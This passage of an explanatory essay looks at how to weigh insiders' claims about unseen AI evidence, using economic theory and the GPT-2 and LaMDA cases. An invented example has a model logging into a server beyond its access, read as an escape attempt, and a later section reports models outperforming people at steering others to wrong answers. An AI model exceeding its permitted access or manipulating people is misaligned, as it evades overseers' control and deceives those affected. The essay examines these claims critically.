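# Insider appeals to unseen internal evidence about AI, and how they later checked out

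## What an appeal to unseen evidence is and how much it should move a listener

An appeal to unseen evidence is a public claim whose support, according to the speaker, exists inside a company, where the audience cannot inspect it at the time. In artificial intelligence (AI), the speaker is usually an insider, meaning a current or former employee, executive or board member who has, or once had, access to an AI developer's non-public systems or data. Such appeals are common in AI because developers finish training models well before releasing them, and may use them internally in the meantime. Until release, only staff know how a model behaves. OpenAI made such an appeal in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. A Google engineer made one in 2022, when he said publicly that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient.

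A listener has to decide how much to believe such a claim before anyone outside can check it. Most of the useful theory comes from information economics, which studies dealings between people who know different things. Its standard examples are salesmen, boxes of apples and used cars. These apply to AI companies better than one might expect, though they fit poorly in a few places.

### Opinions, results and appeals

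Listeners also have to take ordinary expert opinions on trust. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) remarks that a doctor who wanted to explain to a patient everything he had contributed to the study of ulcers might first have to teach the patient four years of medicine. But every other doctor already has that training, so the patient can get a second opinion. Outside experts can't check an appeal to unseen evidence in this way, because they don't have access to the evidence. An excellent AI researcher at another institution may have a better sense of what is plausible than a lay listener, but she knows no more about what the hidden test logs contain.

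A published result comes with its evidence, or at least with a method that a stranger could repeat. Many cases fall in between, as when a company publishes a test score, a chart and a page of explanation for a model that nobody outside the company can run. This still counts as an appeal to unseen evidence until someone outside can repeat the test, because the support for the score isn't public. Once the company releases the model, the appeal becomes an ordinary claim that anyone can test, and most of the checking happens this way.

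### Observation, interpretation, forecast

Claims of this sort usually combine several assertions that need different evidence. In an invented example, an engineer resigns from a company called Harrow and writes that in testing last month its next model logged into a server that nobody had given it access to. The engineer also writes that the model is trying to escape, and that if Harrow releases it, a serious break-in will follow within a year.

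The login is the observation, which is what somebody saw or measured. Harrow's logs could confirm or refute it in an afternoon. The claim that the model is trying to escape is the interpretation, which is what the observation is said to mean. The logs alone can't settle this, because the password may have been in a file that the engineers had told the model to read, and the instructions may have asked for all available data. To tell the two readings apart, someone would have to remove the file, change the instructions and run the test again. The break-in is the forecast, which is what the claim says will happen next. Testing it would require releasing the model and waiting a year, so if Harrow cancels the release, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

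The engineer has an enormous advantage over the audience in knowing whether the login happened. He has a smaller advantage in knowing what it means, since other people might read the same logs better than he does. He has hardly any in predicting the break-in, because the outcome depends on attackers and defenders who don't work for Harrow. Audiences tend to trust the last claim more than they should because they trust the first. Suppose a listener gives the login a 90% chance, the escape reading 40% if the login happened, and the break-in 30% if both are right. The chance that the engineer is right about all three is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or just under 11%, even though the listener trusts him almost completely about what he saw.

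For the same reason a single verdict on a whole episode would mislead. Each part gets its own, and the verdict describes how that part stands today:

- Confirmed: people other than the speaker have obtained evidence that bears the part out.
- Partly confirmed: the part holds in a weaker form than the speaker gave it, or for some of the cases it covered.
- Refuted: the evidence that later came out contradicts it.
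- Not testable: no obtainable evidence would decide it, either because nobody agrees on a test (sentience is the obvious example) or because the condition attached to a forecast never came about.
- Open: evidence that would decide it exists or could exist, and it has not yet come out.

The last two are easy to confuse, which benefits speakers. The claim about the login is open if Harrow still has the logs, because someone could check them. But if Harrow scraps the model, no one can test the prediction of a break-in, and the engineer can always say that his warning prevented it.

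### Why the evidence stays inside

Trade secrecy is the most common reason companies give for withholding evidence. A developer that has found a better way to train models loses its lead by describing it. Economists count this as a cost of disclosure, which Zhu, in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, defines as the harm to a firm's prospects when competitors, employees or others can use what it reveals. Individuals more often point to confidentiality terms, including those that some AI companies have imposed on departing staff. The third reason is that some evidence is dangerous to publish, such as a working method for breaking into widely used software or for making a pathogen.

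All of these are good reasons, but a speaker with no evidence can give every one of them. A company without a breakthrough will cite secrecy in the same words as a company that has one. A contract binds the person who signed it whether the files he saw were alarming or dull. Hazard is the most awkward reason, because the worse the alleged danger, the stronger the case for withholding all proof of it.

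The reasons for withholding evidence have limits, which can help a listener judge the appeal. They justify keeping the material unpublished much better than they justify showing it to no one. A company can let an outside tester use a model for a week without explaining how it trained the model, and an insider can take documents to a regulator or a court. The reasons also expire when software makers patch the flaw, competitors catch up, or the company waives the contract. A speaker who still shows nothing after that can no longer rely on the original reason.

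### The size of the update

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Statisticians call the fraction at the end the likelihood ratio. When an insider appeals to unseen evidence, the only evidence available to the public is that the insider has spoken up.

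Suppose a listener initially gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose an insider would speak up for the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, through error, ambition or a wish for attention. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Multiplying 1/9 by 2.7 gives odds of about 0.3, or a probability of about 23%. Equivalently, of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and insiders speak up for about 80 of them, while 900 are false and insiders speak up for about 270. So about 80 of the 350 claims the public hears are true, which is again about 23%.

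If the listener relies on a check instead of the insider's word, and the check passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 18. It raises the odds that the claim is true from 1/9 to 2, and the probability from 10% to about 67%.

The rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for AI insiders. Most of the work is done by the 30%, as becomes plain when it varies and the 80% stays fixed:

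| Chance that an insider speaks up if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after hearing it, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 64% |
| 10% | 8 | 47% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 13% |
| 80% | 1 | 10% |

Nearly all insiders would speak up if their claim were true, so how much the claim should move a listener depends on how often people in that position make such claims when they are false. That rate varies with the company, the audience and the rewards.

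An enthusiast and a sceptic can agree on which evidence is better even if the starting figure of 10% is arbitrary too and they never agree on one. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls one signal more favourable than another if it leads to a higher final belief from every starting belief that leaves room for doubt. "Higher" here means first-order stochastic dominance, so anyone who prefers larger values of the unknown quantity would prefer the gamble that the better signal describes. He proves that this happens exactly when the better signal has the larger likelihood ratio for every pair of possible values. A claim that is either true or false has only one pair, so there is only one ratio to compare, which is 18 for passing the check and 2.7 for the insider's word. Passing the check is therefore stronger evidence from any such starting belief.

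Milgrom also defines a neutral signal as one that is equally probable whatever the truth is and so leaves beliefs unchanged. An excuse that honest and dishonest speakers would offer equally often is neutral in this sense, so it should make a listener neither more nor less inclined to trust the speaker.

If three insiders reached the same conclusion independently, the listener could apply the factor of 2.7 three times, for a combined factor of about 19, roughly the same as for the outside check. But colleagues' conclusions are rarely independent. Three engineers who watched the same demonstration and discussed it with each other could all be making the same mistake, so their combined testimony is little more evidence than the first engineer's alone.

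### Talk that costs nothing

The 30% covered everything that might lead an insider to make a false claim. One such reason is that the speaker and the listener want different things, which economists have studied through cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, cannot be verified and carry no penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows the value of some quantity and sends a message to a receiver who does not, and who then takes an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of talking and listening that neither side gains by abandoning, the sender divides the possible values into bands and in effect reports only which band the true value falls in.

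For example, suppose the danger of a new system is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants precautions that match the danger exactly, and the insider wants them 0.1 higher. The insider can't credibly report an exact number. If the public took his numbers at face value, he would report 0.6 when he saw 0.5. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, he would then report 0.7, and so on. But he can credibly use two coarse words, say "mild" for anything below 0.3 and "grave" for anything above. The public responds to "mild" with precautions of 0.15 and to "grave" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If he sees exactly 0.3, he wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he is indifferent between the two words. Below 0.3 he prefers 0.15 and above 0.3 he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie.

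When the gap between the speaker's and listener's preferences is 0.01, the speaker's messages can distinguish as many as seven bands, but when the gap is 0.25 or more, they carry no information. Sobel and Crawford prove that communication is, in this sense, more informative when preferences are closer.

The bands also differ in size. "Grave" covers seven tenths of the range and "mild" only three tenths, because the insider leans towards alarm. Reassurance from such a speaker is therefore the more precise message. For an executive who is raising money and leans towards excitement, an admission that the new model is disappointing is more precise, since "this is remarkable" could describe most of the range. Listeners sometimes mistake a company's warning about its own product's dangers for a statement against interest, but "too powerful to release" is also a boast, and it can attract investors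 and recruits.

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports experiments in which senders consistently revealed more of the truth than theory predicts for people who care only about their payoffs. Messages did become less informative as the interests of sender and receiver moved apart, as predicted, and average payoffs came close to those of the most informative equilibrium. The senders' extra honesty is a reason not to treat a motive to exaggerate as proof of exaggeration, though it is hard to say how far the result applies to people with careers and shares at stake.

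### When silence is informative

The result is very different under the opposite assumption, that the speaker can withhold whatever he likes but cannot lie, because anyone can verify a statement afterwards at no cost. In Grossman's example, a seller has a closed box that may hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know he has counted them. If he says the box contains at least six, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

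If sellers of two different qualities made the same vague statement, buyers could not tell them apart and would pay a price in between. The better seller would earn more by stating his exact quality, so he would do that, leaving only the worse seller making the vague statement. The same reasoning applies to any two qualities, so no seller can hide his quality by being vague. Milgrom reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that any missing data is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

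Applied to AI, this would be a harsh rule, because listeners would always draw a conclusion the speaker doesn't want. If a company hinted at a marvellous internal result and showed nothing, they would conclude that it had no result. If a developer said nothing about its safety tests, they would conclude that it did badly on them. If an employee spoke of alarming documents without describing them, they would conclude that he had seen the least alarming documents that fit his words.

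The rule needs conditions that AI companies seldom meet, the first of which is that listeners can verify claims. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, cautions that his conclusions about voluntary disclosure seem to depend on assuming that sellers cannot misrepresent anything. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik divides most theoretical work on direct communication into models where speakers can lie freely and models where they can stay silent but not lie. Real situations usually fall somewhere between the two, as insider claims about AI do. An executive who states a false score for a model that the company will release next month is likely to be caught, but runs little risk by saying that the next model will astonish people. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague for anyone to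 verify because it is unclear what "best" means.

The listener must also be able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that his basic model in effect lets the buyer verify the sentence "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can rarely do that with an AI company, because they have no list of the tests it ran. In another version of the model, the buyer has time for only a few of the salesman's data points, so the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The same caution applies to striking transcripts. If a model does something eerie by chance in 1% of its runs, an engineer who looks through 400 runs has a 98% chance of finding at least one example; with 10 runs the chance is under 10%. The transcript looks the same in both cases, and the audience for one leaked transcript, unlike Milgrom's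 buyer, doesn't know how many others exist.

A company may also keep a result hidden because revealing it would give away secrets. Suppose an audience would value the result at anything from 0 to 100, with each value equally likely, and the company would lose 20 by giving away those secrets. A company with a result worth 90 will reveal it and keep 70. A company with a result worth 25 would keep only 5, so it does better by staying quiet and letting people guess. If every company with a result below some threshold T stays quiet, people will guess the average, T/2. A company exactly at the threshold gains equally from speaking and staying quiet, so T − 20 = T/2, and T is 40. People will therefore guess that a hidden result is worth 20, whereas they would guess zero if companies lost nothing by revealing results. If the loss rises to 50, the threshold reaches 100, so even the best result stays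 hidden and people learn nothing from silence.

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that a firm's threshold for disclosing information rises with the cost of disclosure, as Richardson (2001) summarises in *Discretionary Disclosure*. Verrecchia later showed that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does the firm more harm. By that reasoning, an outsider should be a little more suspicious of a company that claims an exact measurement but withholds it than of one that reports a general impression.

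The reasons for secrecy listed earlier matter because if disclosure would harm a company, its silence doesn't necessarily mean that its evidence is weak. But the audience can't observe that harm either, and a company that would lose nothing by disclosing has a strong incentive to claim it would.

Grossman suggests that sellers who cannot prove quality in advance can offer a warranty on a later event that both sides will be able to see. A lawyer, for example, can charge a small fee if he loses and a large one if he wins, instead of taking a client through all his old cases. Similarly, an insider who cannot show the logs can predict an event by a certain date and accept a penalty for being wrong. The engineer from Harrow might specify what counts as a serious break-in and promise a public retraction, or a sum of money, if none occurs within a year of release. Grossman notes that without a warranty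 or similar device, buyers will treat all sellers as identical, which hurts the good ones. Honest insiders who make vague claims suffer in much the same way, because listeners can't distinguish them from dishonest ones.

### What a personal sacrifice adds

Some insiders give up money so they can speak. The usual example is an employee who gives up equity (company shares or options) to leave and talk freely. Economists would treat this as a costly signal. In the classic case, which Milgrom credits to Michael Spence's 1973 work, talented workers use higher education to show employers their talent. This works because more talented workers buy more education than less talented ones do. If everyone bought the same amount, employers could infer nothing about talent from a degree, however expensive it was.

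The sacrifice must therefore be large, and it must also be one that someone who did not believe the claim would refuse to make. Giving up a large holding in a thriving company meets that second test fairly well. Giving up nearly worthless options does not, and neither does a resignation followed by a book contract or a better-paid post at a competitor, since the net loss may be close to zero. The public also needs to be able to see the loss, because an insider's own account of what he gave up is another statement to take on trust.

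Even a perfect signal of this kind can persuade a listener only so much, because the prospect of a financial loss screens out people who doubt their own claim but not those who are sincerely mistaken. In the earlier example, insiders would voice 30% of false claims. Suppose 20 of those 30 points come from people who do not believe what they are saying and 10 from people who believe it and are wrong. If a heavy loss deters the whole first group, the likelihood ratio rises from 2.7 to 8, and a listener who started at 10% ends at 47%. If the loss is then doubled, some sincere people will decide that they cannot afford to speak, but there is no reason to expect the mistaken ones to drop out faster than the correct ones. If half of each group falls silent, the rates drop from 80% and 10% to 40% and 5%, so the ratio is still 8, and no larger loss will raise it further.

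There is some reason to expect even sincere insiders to overestimate how serious their evidence is. Milgrom describes the winner's curse, familiar from auctions of oil rights. Bidders' estimates of a tract's value scatter around the truth, and the bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, so winners overestimate the value on average. Something similar may happen inside a company. If 100 people see the same worrying test and each forms an honest opinion of how serious it is, the one who resigns over it will probably be the one with the most extreme opinion, who is also the most willing to give up his shares. The public then hears an overestimate even though nobody has lied. Bidders protect themselves by lowering their bids and gathering more information before the sale. A listener can similarly ask how many colleagues saw the same material and drew a milder conclusion, while allowing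 for those whose contracts keep them quiet.

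## GPT-2, checked by releasing the model (2019)

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI introduced it on 14 February 2019 in the post *Better language models and their implications*, which described a model with 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to and rated well.

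That was enough for GPT-2 to beat earlier records on several tests it had not been specifically trained for. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous best was 63.7%, and people score at least 92%. GPT-2 was still far behind specialised systems at translation and summarising. Its prose attracted more attention than its test results. Given an opening line, it could continue for a page or more in a matching style, and OpenAI thought some of the results came close to human quality.

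### What OpenAI withheld, and how it put it

OpenAI published a technical paper, a set of samples, code for generating text and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data, citing "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Possible misuses included writing misleading news stories, impersonating others online, and automatically producing abuse, spam and phishing messages.

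The announcement was more hesitant than its reputation suggests. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some outside researchers could reproduce the model, and claimed only that this would initially limit how many did and give people time to discuss the consequences.

Little of this hesitation reached the headlines. The next day, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed a much firmer judgement to OpenAI, in words that do not appear in its post. In April 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, which compared GPT-2 with a model that Anthropic had just held back, still quoted "too dangerous to release" as OpenAI's own declaration. The difference matters for the verdicts because the phrase is a firm claim about the model, whereas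 OpenAI had expressed a worry about what people might do with it.

Specialists disagreed about whether OpenAI should have withheld the model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, who complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can't continue sustainably unless researchers consider how people will misuse what they release.

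### What was really unseen

GPT-2 was a mild case of appealing to unseen evidence, since anyone could read the paper and the samples and run the small model. But OpenAI's staff admitted in a footnote that they had picked the samples by hand. They also wrote that a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. It sometimes repeated itself or wrote about fires burning under water.

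Only OpenAI could check those rates. Outsiders also couldn't try the full model on their own prompts or find out how easily someone could adapt it by fine-tuning (training it further on a narrower collection of texts).

The hidden evidence therefore concerned the quality of the model's writing much more than its danger. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating, but the post reported no trials of the other uses its staff had imagined. A specialist in spam or propaganda who accepted OpenAI's description of the text could judge at least as well as OpenAI what criminals would do with it.

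### The staged release

OpenAI then released the model in steps, from the smallest version to the largest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the dates:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and samples |
| May | 355 million | Text generated by all four models, and part of the training data |
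| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of numbers are in circulation.

In February the company had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The May update introduced the term "staged release" and the plan behind it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the aim was to give researchers time to test for bias and society time to prepare for misuse and get used to such models.

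The May release allowed the first real outside check. OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each model and each method of generating text, including the 1.5-billion-parameter model it was still withholding. Outsiders could read the full model's unselected output six months before they could run the model themselves.

### How convincing the text was

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, a transparency group, tested how credible readers found the models' articles. In their first study, a person used GPT-2 to generate continuations of a real New York Times article and kept the most readable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the newspaper. Solaiman and colleagues report the results by model size. Readers found the 355-million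 model's articles credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' articles credible about 75% of the time.

The second study removed the human editor, because someone running a large spam or disinformation operation would not want to read everything first. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other unwanted text. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, using a scale of 1 to 4 for each quality. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

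The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. If the rescaling was linear, the full model's score corresponds to an average rating of just under 3 out of 4. The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it to be with more respondents. Nineteen of the full model's 200 readers gave its stories top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model.

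Many readers couldn't follow the story's logic. One complained that a story from the 355-million-parameter model had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that the writer wasn't human. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

These results are enough to confirm the observation that GPT-2 could write coherent and often convincing text. They come from one news subject and an American online panel, but since November 2019 anyone who doubted them has been able to download the model and try it. The critics who called GPT-2 nothing special may have been right about the method, since it was mostly a larger version of OpenAI's previous model. They were wrong if they meant that ordinary readers would find the text unconvincing.

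OpenAI drew opposite lessons from the two studies. In August it wrote that the research on readers had made it more cautious about releasing models. In November, when it announced the last release, it cited the small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 as a reason to go ahead. That was reasonable, because the 774-million model was already public and only the additional risk counted. But by the same reasoning, a developer could release almost anything in small enough steps. The larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with a model that OpenAI had released before Kreps and McCain wrote up this survey in October.

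### Whether the model was dangerous

Solaiman and colleagues found that a simple detector correctly classified passages as human- or machine-written 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Guessing would be right half the time. Another detector, which OpenAI released in November, reached about 95% on the largest model.

Even 95% accuracy is too low for a detector that works alone. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both machine and human posts. It flags 95 machine posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts were written by people. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Spammers could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model that writes their text. When researchers did this, the accuracy of an earlier method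 that used GPT-2 itself as the detector fell from 83–85% to 76%.

The most direct test of a feared use came from the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on right-wing extremist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist writings. They had each version produce about 50 passages, starting from the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". When they compared vocabulary and sorted the passages by topic, the output mostly grouped by ideology, with lapses such as a few lines of right-wing output that attacked Christianity before returning to attacks on Islam. An existing detector could spot much of GPT-2's ordinary output but missed most of the fine-tuned text.

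OpenAI summarised this as a finding that extremist groups can use GPT-2 for misuse. But the people who had used the model this way were academics, and they had not yet tested whether the passages would fool or persuade anyone.

To check for misuse of the model, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising harassment. It found people discussing misuse, which it attributed to press coverage in February, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people discussing it seemed to understand little about machine learning, and OpenAI found no sign that they were writing code. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

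That sentence is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI published it on the day it released the full model, so the monitoring covered only the smaller versions. Solaiman and colleagues also sort potential attackers into people with little skill, people with moderate programming skills, and the most capable, well-funded groups such as those backed by states, and they concede that they could hardly observe the last group. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

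Much of this evidence came from OpenAI or from partners working under its terms. Partners had to show OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them. They also needed its written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. Nothing suggests that OpenAI suppressed a result, and some of the partners' findings, such as the extremist passages, made release look riskier.

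The interpretation that the full model was dangerous enough in 2019 to justify withholding it is partly confirmed. People could use GPT-2 for several of the purposes on OpenAI's list, but they could do some of that with the smallest version, which had been public since February. Another research group, Adelani and colleagues, fine-tuned that 124-million-parameter model to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was "not as immediate as we previously thought". Getting the model to produce convincing messages consistently still took a lot of human supervision.

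### Two students and $50,000 of computing

In August 2019, before the nine months were over, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a full-sized copy of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Both were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. They and their colleagues describe the work in *OpenGPT-2*.

They gathered their own training data because OpenAI had not released its dataset. They followed OpenAI's method, starting from links that Reddit users had rated well and removing duplicates and very short documents. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. On most standard collections of text, their model predicted the next word about as well as OpenAI's. They estimated the cost of training at about $50,000 at cloud-computing prices, though Google had provided the computing.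 By 2023, people were downloading their dataset close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023).

Gokaslan and Cohen gave two reasons for publishing. They argued that if two beginners could copy the model, many others could too, so secrecy offered little protection. They also thought large models were the best tools for detecting text from other large models, so withholding them hurt defenders. OpenAI's later experiments weaken the second reason, because its best detector was built from a different kind of model, one not designed to write text. That detector still had to be trained on passages from GPT-2, and it was most reliable when trained on passages from the larger versions, generated by a mix of methods. Defenders had had access to passages from all four sizes since May, but these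 were generated by only two of the three methods that OpenAI later tested.

Other groups had replicated GPT-2 in some form earlier without publicizing it, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

### Whether the delay prevented the harm

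OpenAI warned that people "could" use GPT-2 for deception and abuse on a large scale. It gave no date or number, so nothing could refute the warning if taken literally. But as a reason for withholding the model, the warning implied that release would make serious misuse noticeably more likely. That claim has been testable since the full model's release in November 2019.

The harm did not come, and a defender of OpenAI can say that the delay prevented it. Kreps and McCain, in *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, welcomed the delay because it allowed time to monitor use and put safeguards in place. But if the delay had been preventing widespread misuse, misuse should have risen sharply when it ended. Signs of that rise should have appeared from August, when the 774-million-parameter model, nearly as convincing to readers as the full model, came out and the Brown copy followed.

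The opposite argument, that replication made the delay pointless, goes a little too far. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, made a version of it in 2019, and The Decoder quotes her as saying that a staged release was not very useful for work so easy to copy, although it might set a precedent. For about six months, though, those who had copied the full model didn't publish it, and Leahy's change of mind suggests that the debate OpenAI had started was part of the reason. Other developers, including the Grover team, also held back their largest versions. (Delay can fail much faster than this. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the case of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access to a hosted version.)

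The difficulty for the defence is that the delay could only hinder people who would download a model but couldn't build one. OpenAI had watched these people most closely and found that they had neither plans nor skills. A state agency or a large criminal group could afford $50,000 and a few engineers to build its own model, so it never needed OpenAI's copy. Solaiman and colleagues themselves expected staged release to affect mainly low- and mid-tier attackers. It can't be tested whether nine months of articles about fake text made the public more sceptical, as OpenAI had hoped.

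The forecast was refuted for GPT-2 itself, though secret use by states could have gone undetected. Some of the best evidence is how the people behind the warning have talked about it since, because they would have had every reason to point to any serious harm GPT-2 caused after its release. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, has instead criticized such forecasts. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark writes that well-founded predictions about AI do come true eventually, but that "we have a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely. Clark thought this was a serious problem for anyone using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

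In March 2025, OpenAI went further, giving GPT-2 in a statement on safety as an example of treating systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" (quoted at length in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*). It attributed this caution to an old belief that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can, would arrive in one sudden leap, so that earlier systems were mainly a chance to practise. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the step-by-step approach that OpenAI now presented as the alternative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI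 breakthrough theory*.

The dates mostly support Brundage. The February post contained no schedule for larger models, but from May onwards OpenAI was clearly using the results of each release to decide on the next. The lack of harm also doesn't prove that the caution was a mistake. A nine-month delay that slightly inconvenienced researchers could have been reasonable in February 2019 if the chance of serious misuse was even a few per cent. It is harder to say whether OpenAI had grounds for such an estimate, since it never published one.

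### The feared uses after GPT-2

The cost of training a model like GPT-2 no longer protects anyone from it. In January 2026, Willison (2026) relayed a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had spent roughly $73 and about three hours training a model that outscored GPT-2 on a measure combining 22 tests. The equivalent cost in 2019 was $43,000. Anyone can also download much stronger models or use them through a website. Solaiman and her co-authors had warned that somebody would eventually build an easy public interface for producing synthetic text in bulk, and that unskilled people could then do harm with it. OpenAI itself later offered GPT-3, the next model in the series, through an online interface for programmers.

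Later models have the abilities that OpenAI feared. In *Import AI 414*, a 2025 issue of his newsletter, Clark describes an experiment by a large international group of researchers in which language models, particularly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were better than people at steering others towards an answer, right or wrong. This goes well beyond what Kreps and McCain measured, which was only whether readers found a story credible. But the experiment measured what models can do in a controlled setting and didn't count fake articles or frauds.

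People have also used later models to produce something close to the automated spam on OpenAI's list. According to The Decoder, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that he and his colleagues had for a time received what they called "AI slop", machine-written security reports that were obviously wrong or of low quality, though he found it more funny than worrying. The forecast is therefore partly confirmed for later models. Their ability to deceive people is well established and some bulk abuse has followed, but neither the experiment nor the junk reports can show whether machine-written disinformation has done damage on the scale OpenAI had in mind.

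## LaMDA, checked by publishing the conversations (2022)

Three years after GPT-2, Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that LaMDA, the company's conversational system, was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. Almost nobody outside Google could use LaMDA, but Lemoine supported his claim by publishing what it had written to him.

### What Lemoine had access to

LaMDA (Language Models for Dialog Applications) was a family of models that Google built for open-ended conversation. The largest had 137 billion parameters, about ninety times as many as GPT-2 (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, then paid people to rate its replies and used the ratings for further training. LaMDA generated several replies, dropped any that looked unsafe, and returned the one with the best quality score. It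 could also use tools such as a search system or a calculator. Replies scored well if they were sensible, specific and interesting. Raters counted a reply as interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful, so Google had in effect tuned LaMDA to choose replies that people would find striking.

Lemoine had worked at Google since 2015, most recently in its Responsible AI organisation. He began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021 to test it for discriminatory or hateful language, according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), the Washington Post story that made him famous. In Mind Matters' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023), he described asking LaMDA to finish a story about a man applying for a bank loan, then changing the man's age or race to see whether the ending changed.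 This is a sound experiment because only one detail varies at a time, but his interview with LaMDA about sentience has no such control.

He talked to LaMDA through an internal chat page that offered a choice of personas. He was never on the team that built the system, as he told Futurism in 2023, and the page didn't show which model was behind the persona he used. His advantage over the public was that he could talk to LaMDA for as long as he liked, but he knew much less about how it worked than the people who had made it.

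### From the memo to the dismissal

In April 2022, Lemoine sent Google's top executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", based on conversations from late March. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into his claims and dismissed them. Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google.

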